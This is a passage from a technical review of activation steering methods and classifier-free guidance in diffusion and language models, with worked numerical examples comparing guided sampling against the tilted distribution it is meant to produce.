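−(h₁ − 1) + (h₁ + 1)/4 = 5/4 − (3/4)h₁

which is zero at h₁ = 5/3 and negative beyond it. Suppose that an activation starts at the unwanted mean and the operator adds α times the mean difference:

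| α | Position on the first axis | Log-density ratio r | Gradient there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −0.61 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.89 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 3 | 1.39 | −1.0 |
| 3 | 5 | −2.11 | −2.5 |

At the starting point, the gradient equals the mean difference exactly. By α = 2 the gradient has reversed direction, but the fixed vector still pushes the activation the original way. At α = 3 the activation looks more like the unwanted behaviour than it did before steering. This happens because the unwanted distribution is broader, so most activations far from the centre, in any direction, come from it.

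However, this result only describes densities. An activation at 5 would be rare under either behaviour, and we can't tell from the ratio what text a model would write from there.

### Which fixed direction steers best

Gaussian shape, equal covariances and spherical covariance are all empirical assumptions, and so is the idea that making an activation resemble the wanted ones will produce the wanted behaviour. Theory can still say something about which fixed direction to prefer. Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, set out to show that the mean difference beats its rivals without assuming any particular distribution. They ask for the vector that brings each unwanted activation as close as possible to its wanted partner:

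minimise E‖h⁺ − h⁻ − v‖²

The solution is v = E[h⁺ − h⁻], because the mean is always the constant that minimises expected squared error.

Two popular alternatives may not find this vector. One takes the first principal component of the pair differences, the direction in which they vary most. If every pair differs by exactly the same vector v\*, the differences have no variance, so the principal component is undefined even though v\* is a perfect steering vector. The other uses the weights of a trained classifier. Im and Li show that the first training step from near-zero weights goes roughly along v\*, but later steps can turn away from it, and the final weights may also have the wrong length.

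They tested the methods on a Llama 7B chat model with seven behaviours, steering at the same layer and choosing each multiplier on a validation set. Steering with the mean difference produced the highest average probability of the right answer on all seven, 6 to 25 percentage points above the runner-up. For corrigibility, that probability was 85.7 per cent, compared with 79.5 per cent for the classifier weights and 64.3 per cent for the principal component of the differences.

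The theorem is sound, but it concerns only positions in activation space, not the model's output. It also concerns an average, so the steering vector can suit individual inputs poorly, as Im and Li acknowledge. They also note that a classifier's vector can be much shorter than the ideal one, but their experiment only tried multipliers up to 3. The classifier may therefore have done worse partly because its vector wasn't scaled up enough.

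Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, found a similar gap between a logistic probe's direction and the mean difference. They trained both probes on true and false statements about cities, then used the directions to push Llama-2-13B toward treating false statements about Spanish vocabulary as true. On a scale where 1 means the model labels false statements "true" as confidently as true ones, the logistic probe's direction scored 0.13 and the mean difference 0.77. In the 70B model, the scores were 0.55 and 0.58. The two probes were about equally accurate as classifiers, so accuracy can't explain the gap in the 13B model.

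Their explanation is the correlation effect described above. If an unrelated feature overlaps with truth, logistic regression tilts away from it to reduce interference, so the resulting direction no longer represents truth. Marks and Tegmark also prove that, with unlimited data and equal covariances, the logistic direction is Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋). *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (2026) reports that this equivalence holds well in practice, with similarity scores computed from the two directions correlating above 0.99 on balanced, well-separated data.

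Step size again complicates the comparison. Marks and Tegmark scaled each direction so that adding it to the average false statement's activation gave the same score, on that direction's own probe, as the average true statement's activation. The logistic step is therefore shorter than the mean-difference step. Its length is the mean difference's length multiplied by the cosine of the angle between the two directions.

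Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, removed this problem by comparing directions at equal off-target KL, measured on 200 neutral sentences. They studied a whole family of directions,

v(λ) ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋)

Small values of λ give a vector close to the Gaussian gradient, and very large values give the mean difference. The λI term is needed because the experiments had fewer examples than activation dimensions, so the estimated covariance matrix has no inverse on its own.

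The tests covered truthfulness and sentiment in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. In all six combinations, the direction that best detected the concept came from a λ close to the average variance within a class. On held-out text, that direction scored a random positive example above a random negative one 96 to 98 per cent of the time, compared with 60 to 89 per cent for the mean difference. If the classes shared a spherical covariance, the mean difference would also have been the best detector, so these models clearly don't meet the condition for CAA to equal the gradient. At the small-λ end, the two directions were roughly 63 to 76 degrees apart, a much wider angle than in the worked example.

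Steering worked best much closer to the mean difference. For truthfulness, the direction at the detector's optimum shifted the model's preference for true answers only 21 to 64 per cent as much as the mean difference did. For sentiment, an intermediate direction beat the mean difference by 27 to 56 per cent, but that gain disappeared in two models and shrank in the third when Sadeghi and Becker used the same kind of text for estimating and for steering. Counting only the part of each push that lies along the mean difference predicted where along the family steering would work best.

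Among linear directions, these results show that a fixed vector steers better than the gradient it is usually thought to approximate with less compute. This advantage didn't hold on every task in Zhao and colleagues' tests on four models. The mean difference did better than the probe direction on helpfulness in every model, but the probe reduced toxicity at least as much in every model, and the two split the truthfulness results evenly. Zhao and colleagues searched for the best strength for the probe, which may have helped it.

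### Steering as motion along a path

A linear direction, however well chosen, can't turn round at 5/3. Zhao and colleagues describe steering in a way that covers both fixed vectors and gradients that change with the input. They treat the activation as a moving point whose velocity at each position is v(h):

dh/dt = v(h)

This is an ordinary differential equation (ODE), and the travel time T corresponds to the steering strength. The simplest numerical solution, a single *Euler step*, multiplies the initial velocity by T and adds the result to the starting point. This gives h(T) ≈ h(0) + T·v(h(0)), which is activation addition with α = T.

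When the velocity is constant, one step gives the same exact result as many smaller ones, so the ODE view adds something only when the velocity depends on h. In the example with unequal variances, if the activation starts at −1 and takes ten steps of length 0.6, each in the current direction of the gradient, it reaches 2.0 after five steps. It then alternates between 1.4 and 2.0, on either side of the optimum, and ends at 1.4. A fixed push of the same total length ends at 5.

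Zhao and colleagues choose the velocity using a *barrier function*, a tool from control theory that is positive in a desirable region and negative outside it. If the function always increases as a point moves, a point that enters the region can't leave. They also state that every point eventually enters, but this requires a stronger condition than they give, because the function could keep rising but level off below zero. For contrastive examples, their barrier function is the log-density ratio. For methods such as K-Steering, which follow the gradient of a learned score, a suitable barrier function is that score minus a threshold. Fixed and gradient-based steering then follow the same equation with different velocities.

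Their own method, ODESteer, estimates the ratio with logistic regression on 8,000 random features that approximate quadratic combinations of the activation's coordinates. Quadratic features are a good fit because the log-density ratio of two Gaussians with different covariances is quadratic. ODESteer rescales each activation to unit length before computing the features. It then takes ten Euler steps along the gradient, which is also rescaled to unit length, so every step is equally long and T alone sets the total distance travelled. Any guarantee applies only to the estimated ratio. If the estimate is wrong in some region, the steps there are just as long, but the high score they lead toward is meaningless.

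Zhao and colleagues adopt the log-density ratio as a natural common form for existing methods. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (Dalili, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) instead derives the ratio as a limiting case of an optimal-transport problem.

### Kernels instead of densities

*Kernelized Activation Steering* (Abdullaev, Pham and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to get an input-dependent push without estimating a density ratio, which is difficult in thousands of dimensions. The method keeps the example activations and compares each new activation with them using a *kernel* k(h, h′), a function that measures the similarity of two activations. The score is the average similarity to the wanted examples minus the average similarity to the unwanted ones, and steering follows the gradient of this score.

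With the simplest kernel, the dot product h·h′, the gradient equals the mean difference μ₊ − μ₋ at every input. This derivation makes no assumption about Gaussians or covariance. With a Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖h − h′‖²/2σ²), the gradient moves the activation toward wanted examples and away from unwanted ones, and nearby examples count most. Abdullaev and colleagues set the width σ to the median distance between examples.

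The benefit is clearest when a behaviour takes more than one form. Suppose that, along one axis, unwanted activations sit at 0 and wanted ones at −2 and 2 in equal numbers. Both groups have a mean of 0, so the mean difference is zero and CAA produces no direction. With σ = 1, the kernel gradient is +0.63 at 0.5 and −0.63 at −0.5, which moves each activation toward its nearer wanted cluster. A refusal that can be either curt or apologetic might have this structure, though whether a given behaviour does would have to be measured. In Braun's results on 36 behaviours, fixed vectors were more reliable where the training pairs' differences pointed in similar directions, which suggests that the question matters in practice.

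The kernel score is a difference between smoothed densities, not the logarithm of their ratio, which behaves differently far from the data. With a Gaussian kernel, every attraction and repulsion shrinks almost to zero there, which would be a sensible response to an unfamiliar input. But Abdullaev and colleagues, like Zhao and colleagues, rescale the gradient to unit length before each step. They also usually omit the penalty on distance from the original activation, because they take only one step. An activation from an unrelated prompt, far from every example, therefore gets as large a push as one in the middle of the data.

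## The distribution guidance aims at and the one it produces

All the steering methods described so far have a strength that someone has to choose. In diffusion models, this strength is usually described as the exponent γ in the tilted distribution p(x) p(c|x)^γ, but that description is correct at γ = 1 and generally false at other values. An operator therefore generally can't use the formula to work out how often each kind of output will appear. The description fails for much the same reason in image diffusion, masked diffusion and ordinary language models.

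### Tilting and adding noise do not commute

To end at the tilted distribution, a diffusion sampler needs the score of a noised version of that distribution at every noise level. Guidance supplies a different score, because it adds the noise first and tilts afterwards. Write x₀ for the clean image, xₜ for the noisy one and E[· | xₜ] for an average over the clean images that could lie under xₜ. The two densities, up to a constant, are

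tilt, then add noise: pₜ(xₜ) · E[p(c|x₀)^γ | xₜ]

add noise, then tilt: pₜ(xₜ) · (E[p(c|x₀) | xₜ])^γ

The first expression raises p(c|x₀) to the power γ before averaging over the possible clean images, while the second averages first. Suppose xₜ is equally likely to have come from an image with p(c|x₀) = 0.9 or one with 0.1. At γ = 2, the first expression has the factor 0.41 and the second 0.25. The two agree at γ = 1. They also agree at zero noise, where only one clean image is possible, so the gradients match there even though the sampler has followed the wrong ones at higher noise levels.

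Theorists knew that guidance doesn't produce the tilted distribution it aims at, but most users ignored the mismatch. *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector* (Bradley and Nakkiran, 2024) works out its effect exactly in a one-dimensional example. The unconditional and conditional distributions are Gaussians with mean 0 and variances 2 and 1. At γ = 3 the tilted distribution has variance 0.5, so adding noise of variance 1 gives it variance 1.5. At that noise level, guidance instead uses the score of a Gaussian with variance 1.2, which pulls samples toward the centre 25 per cent more strongly than the score of the noised tilted distribution would.

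The final result depends on the sampler. DDPM, the sampler of Ho and colleagues, adds fresh noise at each step, while DDIM, a popular alternative, adds none. Without guidance both produce the same distribution. With guidance and perfect scores, the final variances are

tilt: 2/(γ + 1)

DDPM: (2 − 2^(2−2γ))/(2γ − 1)

DDIM: 2^(1−γ)

| γ | Tilted distribution | Guided DDPM | Guided DDIM |
|---|---|---|---|
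| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.583 | 0.500 |
| 5 | 0.333 | 0.222 | 0.063 |
| 10 | 0.182 | 0.105 | 0.002 |

For large γ, the DDPM variance is about half that of the tilted distribution. (The paper's text has "about twice", but its formulas give half.) Bradley and Nakkiran note that the two samplers behave more alike on real images than this example suggests, and they leave the reason as an open question.

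### Drift to the edge of a class

In *What does guidance do?*, Chidambaram, Gatmiry and colleagues (2024) studied a case where tilting should have no effect. Two classes have no images in common, so p(c|x) is 1 for every image in the wanted class and 0 for every other image. Raising 1 or 0 to a positive power doesn't change it, so the tilted distribution is the same for every γ above zero. Guided samples still move toward the part of the wanted class farthest from the other class.

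Noise causes the movement. A noisy image between the classes could have come from either, so the classifier for noisy images is uncertain there and its gradient points away from the unwanted class. Guidance multiplies this gradient. Once the noise is almost gone, the classifier's output is again flat across the wanted class, so nothing moves the sample back to the interior.

The proof concerns two intervals on a line, [α₁, α₂] for the wanted class and its mirror image for the other. It assumes perfect scores, a deterministic sampler and a large enough w, where γ = 1 + w. Under these assumptions, the probability that a sample lands in a narrow strip next to the outer edge α₂ approaches 1 exponentially fast as w grows. The bound on the strip's width shrinks slowly, in proportion to 1/√(ln w), so raising w from 10 to 10,000 only halves the bound.

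Gaussian classes have no edge, so samples can keep moving outward. For classes centred on 1 and −1 with unit variance, Chidambaram and colleagues prove that most guided samples lie beyond √w when w is large. The tilted distribution moves much less. At w = 100, it peaks at about 2.5, while guided samples land around 10.

Guidance can also undershoot the tilt. Pfrommer and colleagues derive an exact guided density for a conditional distribution with several clusters and an unconditional distribution that is a single Gaussian. They consider this setup realistic because unconditional image models are cruder than conditional ones. Suppose the conditional clusters are at −3 and 3 and the unconditional Gaussian is at 0, all with unit variance. At γ = 3, the tilted distribution has clusters at −9 and 9, and the middle half of the right-hand cluster runs from 8.3 to 9.7. With a deterministic sampler,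 their formula puts the middle half of the right-hand samples between 7.2 and 9.0. These samples fall short of the tilt and are more spread out, whereas in Bradley and Nakkiran's example they were less spread out. So no general table can convert a guidance scale into the exponent of the tilt it produces.

Errors in the learned scores distort the samples further. In the two-interval example, a strongly guided sample swings past the outer edge of the class before returning, and while it is outside, the sampler depends on scores in regions that training data rarely reach. Chidambaram and colleagues prove that for any non-zero average error there are distributions and score errors for which a large enough w leaves nearly all samples outside the data's support. More accurate scores offer little protection because, apart from smaller factors, the sufficient w grows only as √(log log(1/ε)), where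 ε is the mean squared error. Cutting ε from a thousandth to a trillionth raises this expression by about 30 per cent.

The proof constructs an unfavourable error, so it doesn't show that every imperfect network fails this way, but it does give a plausible mechanism for the distorted pictures people see at high scales. For classes that barely overlap, Chidambaram and colleagues suggest using, as a rule of thumb, the largest scale at which the sampling path doesn't overshoot and come back.

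### What one guided step does

Bradley and Nakkiran also give a positive description of guidance. Let s_c and s_u be the conditional and unconditional scores at the current noise level. In suitable units, one guided DDPM step moves the image along γs_c + (1 − γ)s_u and adds noise. An ordinary DDIM step for the conditional model moves it along ½s_c. Subtracting the second movement from the first leaves

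½ [(2γ − 1) s_c + (2 − 2γ) s_u]

which is half the guided score at a scale of 2γ − 1. A movement along half a score, plus noise of the right size, is a step of *Langevin dynamics*. This is a standard method that, after enough steps, samples from the distribution whose score it follows.

Each guided step combines a *predictor* step, which denoises the image as if there were no guidance, and a *corrector* step, which nudges it toward the tilt of the noised distribution with exponent 2γ − 1 (7 when γ = 4). The corrector never reaches its target because it takes only one step before the noise level and the target change. When Bradley and Nakkiran gave the image generator Stable Diffusion XL more corrector steps per noise level, the guidance looked stronger at the same nominal scale.

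The equivalence is exact only in the limit of infinitely small steps, and it applies only to the noisy sampler. There is no comparable explanation for DDIM, which is more widely used.

The result also doesn't explain why guided pictures look better. Bradley and Nakkiran distinguish two possible reasons. The distribution that ideal guidance produces may be more pleasing than the original, or guidance may keep the sampler away from regions where the network's scores are inaccurate. In a toy example, a small network learned accurate scores near the main cluster of the data and inaccurate ones elsewhere. Guidance concentrated the samples where the scores were accurate, so the learned sampler came closer to the ideal one. A guidance scale may therefore work well partly because it steers samples away from a particular network's errors.

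### Masked diffusion with one token and with two

Masked diffusion models have the same problem, even without Gaussian noise, because they hide part of the text until late in the process. *What Exactly Does Guidance Do in Masked Discrete Diffusion Models* (He, Rojas and Tao, 2025) solves the guided process exactly for texts of one and two tokens, assuming perfect predictions and no numerical error.

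With one token, guidance samples from the tilted distribution exactly. Once the model reveals the token, nothing remains hidden to average over. With two tokens, the probability of the pair (x₁, x₂) is proportional to

tilted probability of (x₁, x₂) × [1/c(x₁) + 1/d(x₂)]

Here c(x₁) is the average of p(c|x)^γ over all texts that begin with x₁, divided by the γth power of the average of p(c|x) over the same texts. The factor d(x₂) is the same ratio over texts whose second token is x₂. The sum has two terms because the model can reveal either position first.

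A small example with pairs of tokens, each taking one of four values, shows the effect at very large γ. Two equally common classes overlap only where both tokens are 2 or 3. The wanted class also covers five pairs that the other class never produces: (1,1), (1,2), (1,3), (2,1) and (3,1). Strong tilting and the guided sampler both remove the overlap. Tilting keeps the five remaining pairs in their original proportions, but the guided sampler doubles the weight of (1,1) relative to the other four. If the five pairs were equally likely within the class, tilting would give each of them 20 per cent, while guidance would give (1,1) 33 per cent and each of the others 17 per cent.

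The order of unmasking causes this. A 1 in either position identifies the wanted class, but a 2 could belong to either class, so strong guidance almost never reveals a 2 first. The sampler therefore reaches (1,2) almost only by revealing the 1 first, but it can reach (1,1) in either order.

He and colleagues conjecture that guidance on longer sequences also favors the parts of a class whose individual tokens are distinctive. When they trained a model on handwritten digits and guided it toward the digit 8, it stopped producing 8s that resembled a 3.

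Rojas, Lai and colleagues (2025) found in a follow-up, *Improving Classifier-Free Guidance in Masked Diffusion*, that guidance also unintentionally changes the speed of generation. In the one-token case, the guided weights add up to a number Z greater than 1, and the standard method multiplies the unmasking rate by Z. When a token would otherwise have a 50 per cent chance of still being masked, Z = 3 lowers this to 12.5 per cent. The model then has to choose many tokens in a few coarse steps, which lowers quality. Dividing the weights by Z removes the effect and requires changing one line of code. Rojas and colleagues also found that strong guidance does harm early in generation, when most tokens are masked, and helps later. This fits the two-token formula, in which the gap between tilting and guidance depends on how much of the text is still masked.

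### Classifier-free guidance in ordinary language models

An autoregressive model doesn't need special training for classifier-free guidance, because it can already make predictions with or without the prompt c. Sanchez, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance*, combine the two predictions as

log P̂(i) = log P(i | text so far) + γ [log P(i | text so far, c) − log P(i | text so far)] + constant

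where i is a candidate token and the constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. Sampling from P̂ takes two forward passes per token, so it almost doubles the computation. The subtracted prediction can also come from a "negative prompt" that describes what to avoid.

The results from 2023 are now mainly of historical interest. At γ = 1.5, LLaMA-7B improved from 73.6 to 81.3 per cent on LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word. PaLM, which has 540 billion weights, scored 77.9 per cent. Scores on most other benchmarks rose too, but all four LLaMA models got worse at answering trivia questions on TriviaQA; the 7B model fell from 56.0 to 52.7 per cent. A little guidance raised accuracy on arithmetic problems with written reasoning. At high guidance scales, the answers still had a valid format but were more often wrong.

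Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested the method on a problem closer to alignment, whether chatbots follow their system prompts. A system prompt holds the developer's standing instructions, which should take precedence over a user's requests. They subtracted the model's prediction for the same conversation without the system prompt, or without its detailed rules. To keep guidance from promoting absurd tokens, they also excluded any token to which the model itself assigned too low a probability.

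Guidance gave consistent gains on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. It gave little or no gain on a version of the model the team had fine-tuned with DPO, a training method that uses pairs of preferred and rejected answers. It also didn't help much on S-RULES, a benchmark in which users try to make the model break explicit rules. Mu and colleagues suggest that guidance amplifies the model's existing tendency to respect system prompts. If so, DPO may already have captured most of the available gain, since it also learns from a contrast between good and bad answers. The weak result on S-RULES matters more for safety, because developers most need the rules to hold when users are deliberately trying to break them.

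### Two tokens are enough to miss the tilt

Sanchez and colleagues derive their method from the tilted distribution over whole texts. They multiply the per-token formula over all the tokens in a text and treat the product as proportional to that distribution. But each step has its own normalizing constant, which depends on the tokens so far, so the constants don't cancel and the product isn't proportional to the tilted distribution.

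Suppose a text begins with token A or token B, each with probability 0.5. After A, one continuation in ten always satisfies the condition c and the others never do, so p(c|A) = 0.1. After B, every continuation satisfies it with probability 0.4.

At γ = 1, both methods give A a probability of 0.05/(0.05 + 0.20), or 20 per cent. At γ = 2, the tilt squares the probability for each finished text. The good continuations of A stay at 1, while every continuation of B drops from 0.4 to 0.16, so A's probability rises to 0.05/(0.05 + 0.08), or 38.5 per cent. Per-token guidance instead squares the averages, 0.1 for A and 0.4 for B, and A's probability falls to 5.9 per cent.

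| γ | Share of A, tilt | Share of A, per-token guidance | Average p(c\|x), tilt | Average p(c\|x), per-token guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| 2 | 38.5% | 5.9% | 0.63 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 79.6% | 0.4% | 0.88 | 0.40 |

The two methods move in opposite directions as γ grows. Stronger per-token guidance makes the finished texts worse at satisfying the condition, because it avoids the only opening that can lead to a perfect text. Every probability in the example is exact, so the error doesn't come from a bad model.

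The example is extreme. The two methods would agree if all continuations of an opening satisfied the condition equally well, and how far real prompts depart from that has to be measured. But the general result holds for text of any length. *Beam Search as Test-Time Self-Distillation via Counterfactual Contexts* (2026) derives the missing factor for a similar reweighting. The paper calls this factor the "future correction", and it accounts for how each token affects the rewards of later ones. Without it, the reweighting is exact only at the last token.

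FUDGE trains a classifier on unfinished texts. With a perfect classifier, it would sample correctly at γ = 1, because the correct weight for an unfinished text is then the average of p(c|x) over its continuations. At γ = 2, the classifier would have to predict the average of p(c|x)² instead.

### Recovering the tilt by resampling

Samplers can correct the error if they run several samples at once. Skreta, Akhound-Sadegh and colleagues (2025), in *Feynman-Kac Correctors in Diffusion*, leave the guided steps as they are and give each of K parallel samples, or *particles*, a weight. The logarithm of the weight grows at the rate

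½ σₜ² γ(γ − 1) ‖s_c − s_u‖²

where σₜ is the noise level of the sampler. From time to time, the method copies particles with high weights and drops those with low ones, a procedure known as *sequential Monte Carlo*. In Bradley and Nakkiran's Gaussian example, the two scores differ most far from the centre, so the weights restore the outlying samples that guidance suppresses.

The weights take almost no extra compute, since guidance needs both scores anyway. Most of the added compute goes to running K samples, and the result is exact only if the scores are perfect and K approaches infinity. *BayesFP* (2026) reports that in practice a few samples often end up with most of the weight, so the computation spent on the others is largely wasted. According to *Catastrophic Compositional Generation* (2026), the method is also less suited to deterministic samplers. *Twist, Don't Tilt* (2026) applies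 a related correction to masked diffusion models whose output has to obey a formal constraint.

For a language model, each text's weight is the product of the per-token normalisers that Sanchez and colleagues drop in their derivation. In the example at γ = 2, the good continuation of A has a probability of 1 with the condition and 0.1 without it, so the normaliser is 1²/0.1 = 10. After B the two predictions agree, so the normaliser is 1. Multiplying A's 5.9 per cent share by 10 and rescaling gives the correct share of 38.5 per cent.

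This works only if some of the samples begin with A. With eight parallel texts, there is a 62 per cent chance that none does, and no weighting can then recover A. More generally, *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* (2025) notes that the number of particles (parallel texts) needed for a good approximation grows exponentially with the KL divergence between the target and the distribution sampled from. Strong guidance and long texts both tend to increase this divergence. Resampling during generation shifts computation toward promising texts, but it still depends on identifying them early.

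The correction may not be worth the extra compute for every task. *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* (2026) compares a token-level approximation with a more compute-intensive sequence-level correction in a related method that combines several reasoning traces. The correction mostly changed the wording of the answers and had little effect on task performance. If an operator has tuned γ by looking at outputs, the true tilt at the same γ may also give worse results, because the tuning already compensated for the approximation's error.

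### What the setting tells an operator

At γ = 1, guidance samples from the model's own distribution given the condition, so an operator can state in advance what it should produce. At higher values, without a correction, γ has to be tuned by experiment. In the Gaussian example, γ = 10 produces a variance of 0.105 or 0.002 depending on the sampler, so a scale tuned on one system may not give the same result on another. A developer who wants 99 per cent of answers to be polite can't calculate the right γ and has to generate answers and count how many are polite.

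Gradient-based control of activations is even further from specifying a target distribution. K-Steering specifies a score to increase, but not how often any text should appear. A fixed steering vector doesn't specify a target distribution at all. An operator has to run the steered model to find out how the later layers process the shifted activations and which texts become more likely.

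## How guidance scale trades fidelity against diversity in diffusion models

As γ rises, individual pictures improve and the range of pictures narrows. This main pattern was already clear in the papers that introduced guidance, and image researchers have measured the effect of γ many times.

### The founding measurements

Dhariwal and Nichol measured both effects on ImageNet pictures of 256 × 256 pixels. Besides FID, precision and recall, they reported the Inception Score (IS). It is high when the Inception network assigns each picture confidently to one class and the pictures together cover all the classes. It doesn't reward variety within a class, so a generator that had memorised a few good photographs of each would score well. These are the results for a model that already receives the class label, with the classifier scales converted to γ:

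| γ | FID | IS | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no guidance) | 10.94 | 101.0 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 4.59 | 186.7 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| 11 | 9.11 | 283.9 | 0.88 | 0.32 |

As the guidance scale increases, precision and IS keep rising while recall keeps falling. FID is best at an intermediate scale because it penalises both malformed pictures and lost variety. In one dimension, with equal means, its formula reduces to (s − sᵣ)², where s and sᵣ are the standard deviations of the generated and the real features. Suppose sᵣ is 1 and, without guidance, malformed pictures stretch s to 1.3, so FID is 0.09. Enough guidance to remove them brings FID to zero. If more guidance then shrinks s to 0.5, FID rises to 0.25, which is worse than with no guidance.

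By this reasoning, a model that makes few bad pictures should need little guidance. Ho and Salimans's results with classifier-free guidance fit this expectation. Their 64-pixel model had an FID of 1.80 without guidance and a best FID of 1.55 at γ = 1.1. Their 128-pixel model started at 7.27 and reached its best FID, 2.43, at γ = 1.3. At γ = 2, the 128-pixel model's FID had risen to 7.86, although its IS had improved from 82 without guidance to 298. At γ = 5, its FID was 21.5 and its IS was 421. (The paper's text describes FID as falling steadily with the scale, but its tables show it rising past the optimum.) Two models are too few to establish a rule, but these results show that the best γ can differ between models.

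The gains in these scores don't depend on fooling a classifier, since classifier-free guidance produced the same trade-off.

Image quality can improve without a loss of diversity. When Dhariwal and Nichol added a second diffusion model that enlarges small pictures, FID fell from 10.94 to 7.49 and precision rose from 0.69 to 0.72, while recall stayed at 0.63. Guidance reduces diversity, but developers accept the loss because guidance raises precision much more than the enlarging model does. Ho and Salimans warned that losing diversity could do harm in deployed systems when some parts of the data are already underrepresented.

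### Early guidance and late guidance

The diversity that guidance removes depends on when it acts during sampling. *Stage-wise Dynamics of Classifier-Free Guidance in Diffusion Models* (Jin, Shi and Gu, 2025) models the pictures that satisfy a condition as several Gaussian clusters, or *modes*, and all pictures together as a single Gaussian centred on zero. In this model, sampling goes through three stages.

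While the picture is still mostly noise, the conditional score contains little more than the average position of the modes, weighted by how common each one is. Guidance strengthens the pull toward that average and moves its target outward, to γ times the average. If two modes at −3 and 3 hold 30 and 70 per cent of the pictures, their weighted average is 1.2, so at γ = 5 the early steps pull toward 6, beyond the more common mode.

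As the noise falls, the modes separate, and each sample settles into the mode whose region it is in. For two modes, Jin and colleagues prove that the rarer mode keeps a region that doesn't shrink as γ grows. It still loses most of its samples, because the early pull has already moved them outside that region.

In the last stage, each sample is close to a single mode, and guidance strengthens the pull toward that mode's centre. Samples in the same mode therefore end up closer together than they would without guidance. The images look sharper but vary less in pose, texture and other details.

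Jin and colleagues illustrate the early effect with the prompt "A view of a bathroom that is clean". Strong early guidance produced mostly rooms with large windows and cool colours, while weak early guidance produced more varied layouts and colours. To isolate the late effect, they ran the sampler partway on a picture of a futuristic city, added small random disturbances and then finished the run. The mean squared difference between the resulting images was 0.0025 with strong late guidance and 0.0103 with weak late guidance. Because each example uses a single prompt, they illustrate the theory but do little to test it.

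*Analytic Distribution of Classifier-Free Guidance for Schedule Design* (Jiang and Ma, 2026) tests the early effect more exactly. Jiang and Ma placed ten possible outputs on a circle and chose a condition that makes four neighbouring ones twice as likely as the other six. The tilted distribution gives these four equal shares at every γ, but under guided sampling with perfect scores, the least frequent of the four appeared 0.67 times as often as the most frequent at γ = 3 and only 0.10 times as often at γ = 9. The two at the ends of the group almost vanished. When Jiang and Ma moved guidance away from the noisiest steps and kept the total amount the same, the ratio at γ = 9 was 0.81, so most of the loss came from the timing of the guidance.

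Their theory gives a reason. For a deterministic sampler, the guided density equals the tilted density multiplied by

exp(−½ γ(γ − 1) ∫ β(s) ‖s_c − s_u‖² ds)

and a constant. The integral runs along the sample's path, s_c and s_u are again the conditional and unconditional scores, and β is the rate at which the forward process adds noise. In a standard schedule β runs from 0.1 to 20, so a constant γ gives the noisiest steps about 200 times the weight of the cleanest ones. That figure overstates the imbalance, since the two scores nearly coincide when the picture is almost pure noise.

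### Magnified features and the zero-noise picture

The exact guided density of Pfrommer and colleagues separates two effects of guidance. It assumes a deterministic sampler, in which the starting noise fixes the final picture, and conditional clusters with the same covariance Σ as the unconditional Gaussian. Their centres μₖ are all equally far from the unconditional mean μ̄. The density is then proportional to

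(magnified mixture at x) × exp(−(γ − 1)/(2γ) · ‖z(x)‖²)

The magnified mixture has its clusters at μ̄ + γ(μₖ − μ̄), with covariance γΣ. This exaggerates how each cluster differs from the average picture. The vector z(x) is the starting noise that leads to picture x, with its length measured relative to Σ.

The exponential factor corrects for the variance of the starting noise. The guided sampler would produce exactly the magnified mixture if that variance were γ times its usual value. With ordinary noise, large values of z are rarer, so the pictures they produce are rarer too. The factor is largest at z = 0, so samples concentrate around the picture the sampler would make from zero noise.

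The example with clusters at −3 and 3 shows how both effects grow at higher scales. Pfrommer and colleagues plot it for four values of γ, and their formula gives these positions for the right-hand cluster:

| γ | Centre in the magnified mixture | Median guided sample | Middle half of guided samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3.0 | 2.3 to 3.7 |
| 3 | 9 | 8.1 | 7.2 to 9.0 |
| 10 | 30 | 27.0 | 25.6 to 28.2 |
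| 20 | 60 | 54.7 | 52.9 to 56.3 |

Here the zero-noise sample is at 0, in the gap between the clusters, where almost no samples land. Half of the samples still go to each side, but both clusters lean toward the middle. At γ = 20, the middle half of the right-hand samples is 3.4 wide, compared with 6.0 in the magnified mixture and 1.3 without guidance. The samples have spread out in absolute terms, but much less than they have moved.

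In this model, the samples can't collapse to a point, because any two starting noises lead to pictures at least as far apart as the noises were (again relative to Σ), whatever the value of γ. But this depends on the conditional clusters being as wide as the unconditional distribution. Jin and colleagues assume narrower clusters and find that guidance contracts them. In Bradley and Nakkiran's example, which also has a narrower conditional distribution, the DDIM variance approaches zero as γ grows. Pfrommer and colleagues acknowledge that equal covariances are unrealistic, so evidence for a limit in real models has to come from experiments.

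They ran these tests on Stable Diffusion 1.5, the 9-billion-parameter image generator FLUX-Klein and their own ImageNet models. As γ rose, clusters moved away from the unconditional mean along the predicted directions rather than random ones. The test design guarantees some of that movement, because the directions came from samples at γ = 12. The predicted inward lean also appeared.

Pfrommer and colleagues also tested which mode guidance favors in FLUX-Klein. They chose prompts whose pictures split almost evenly between two modes at γ = 1, such as a subject facing left or right. They generated 512 pictures per prompt at each scale and sorted them by mode with a vision-language model. Exact zero noise sometimes produced badly distorted images, so they used ordinary noise with its coarse structure removed. The share of pictures that matched the zero-noise picture grew with γ, but some pictures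 of the other mode remained even at high scales. This is the most persuasive of their results, because they identified the favored mode from the theory without using the guided samples.

### Better on average

Guidance can also make an individual picture worse. Jiao, Chen and Li (2025), in *Towards a unified framework for guided diffusion models*, prove that for almost any data distribution, guidance lowers the average of 1/p(c|x) compared with unguided sampling. The proof assumes perfect scores, infinitely small steps and a sampler that adds fresh noise. The result holds from every starting point, but only on average over the noise added afterwards.

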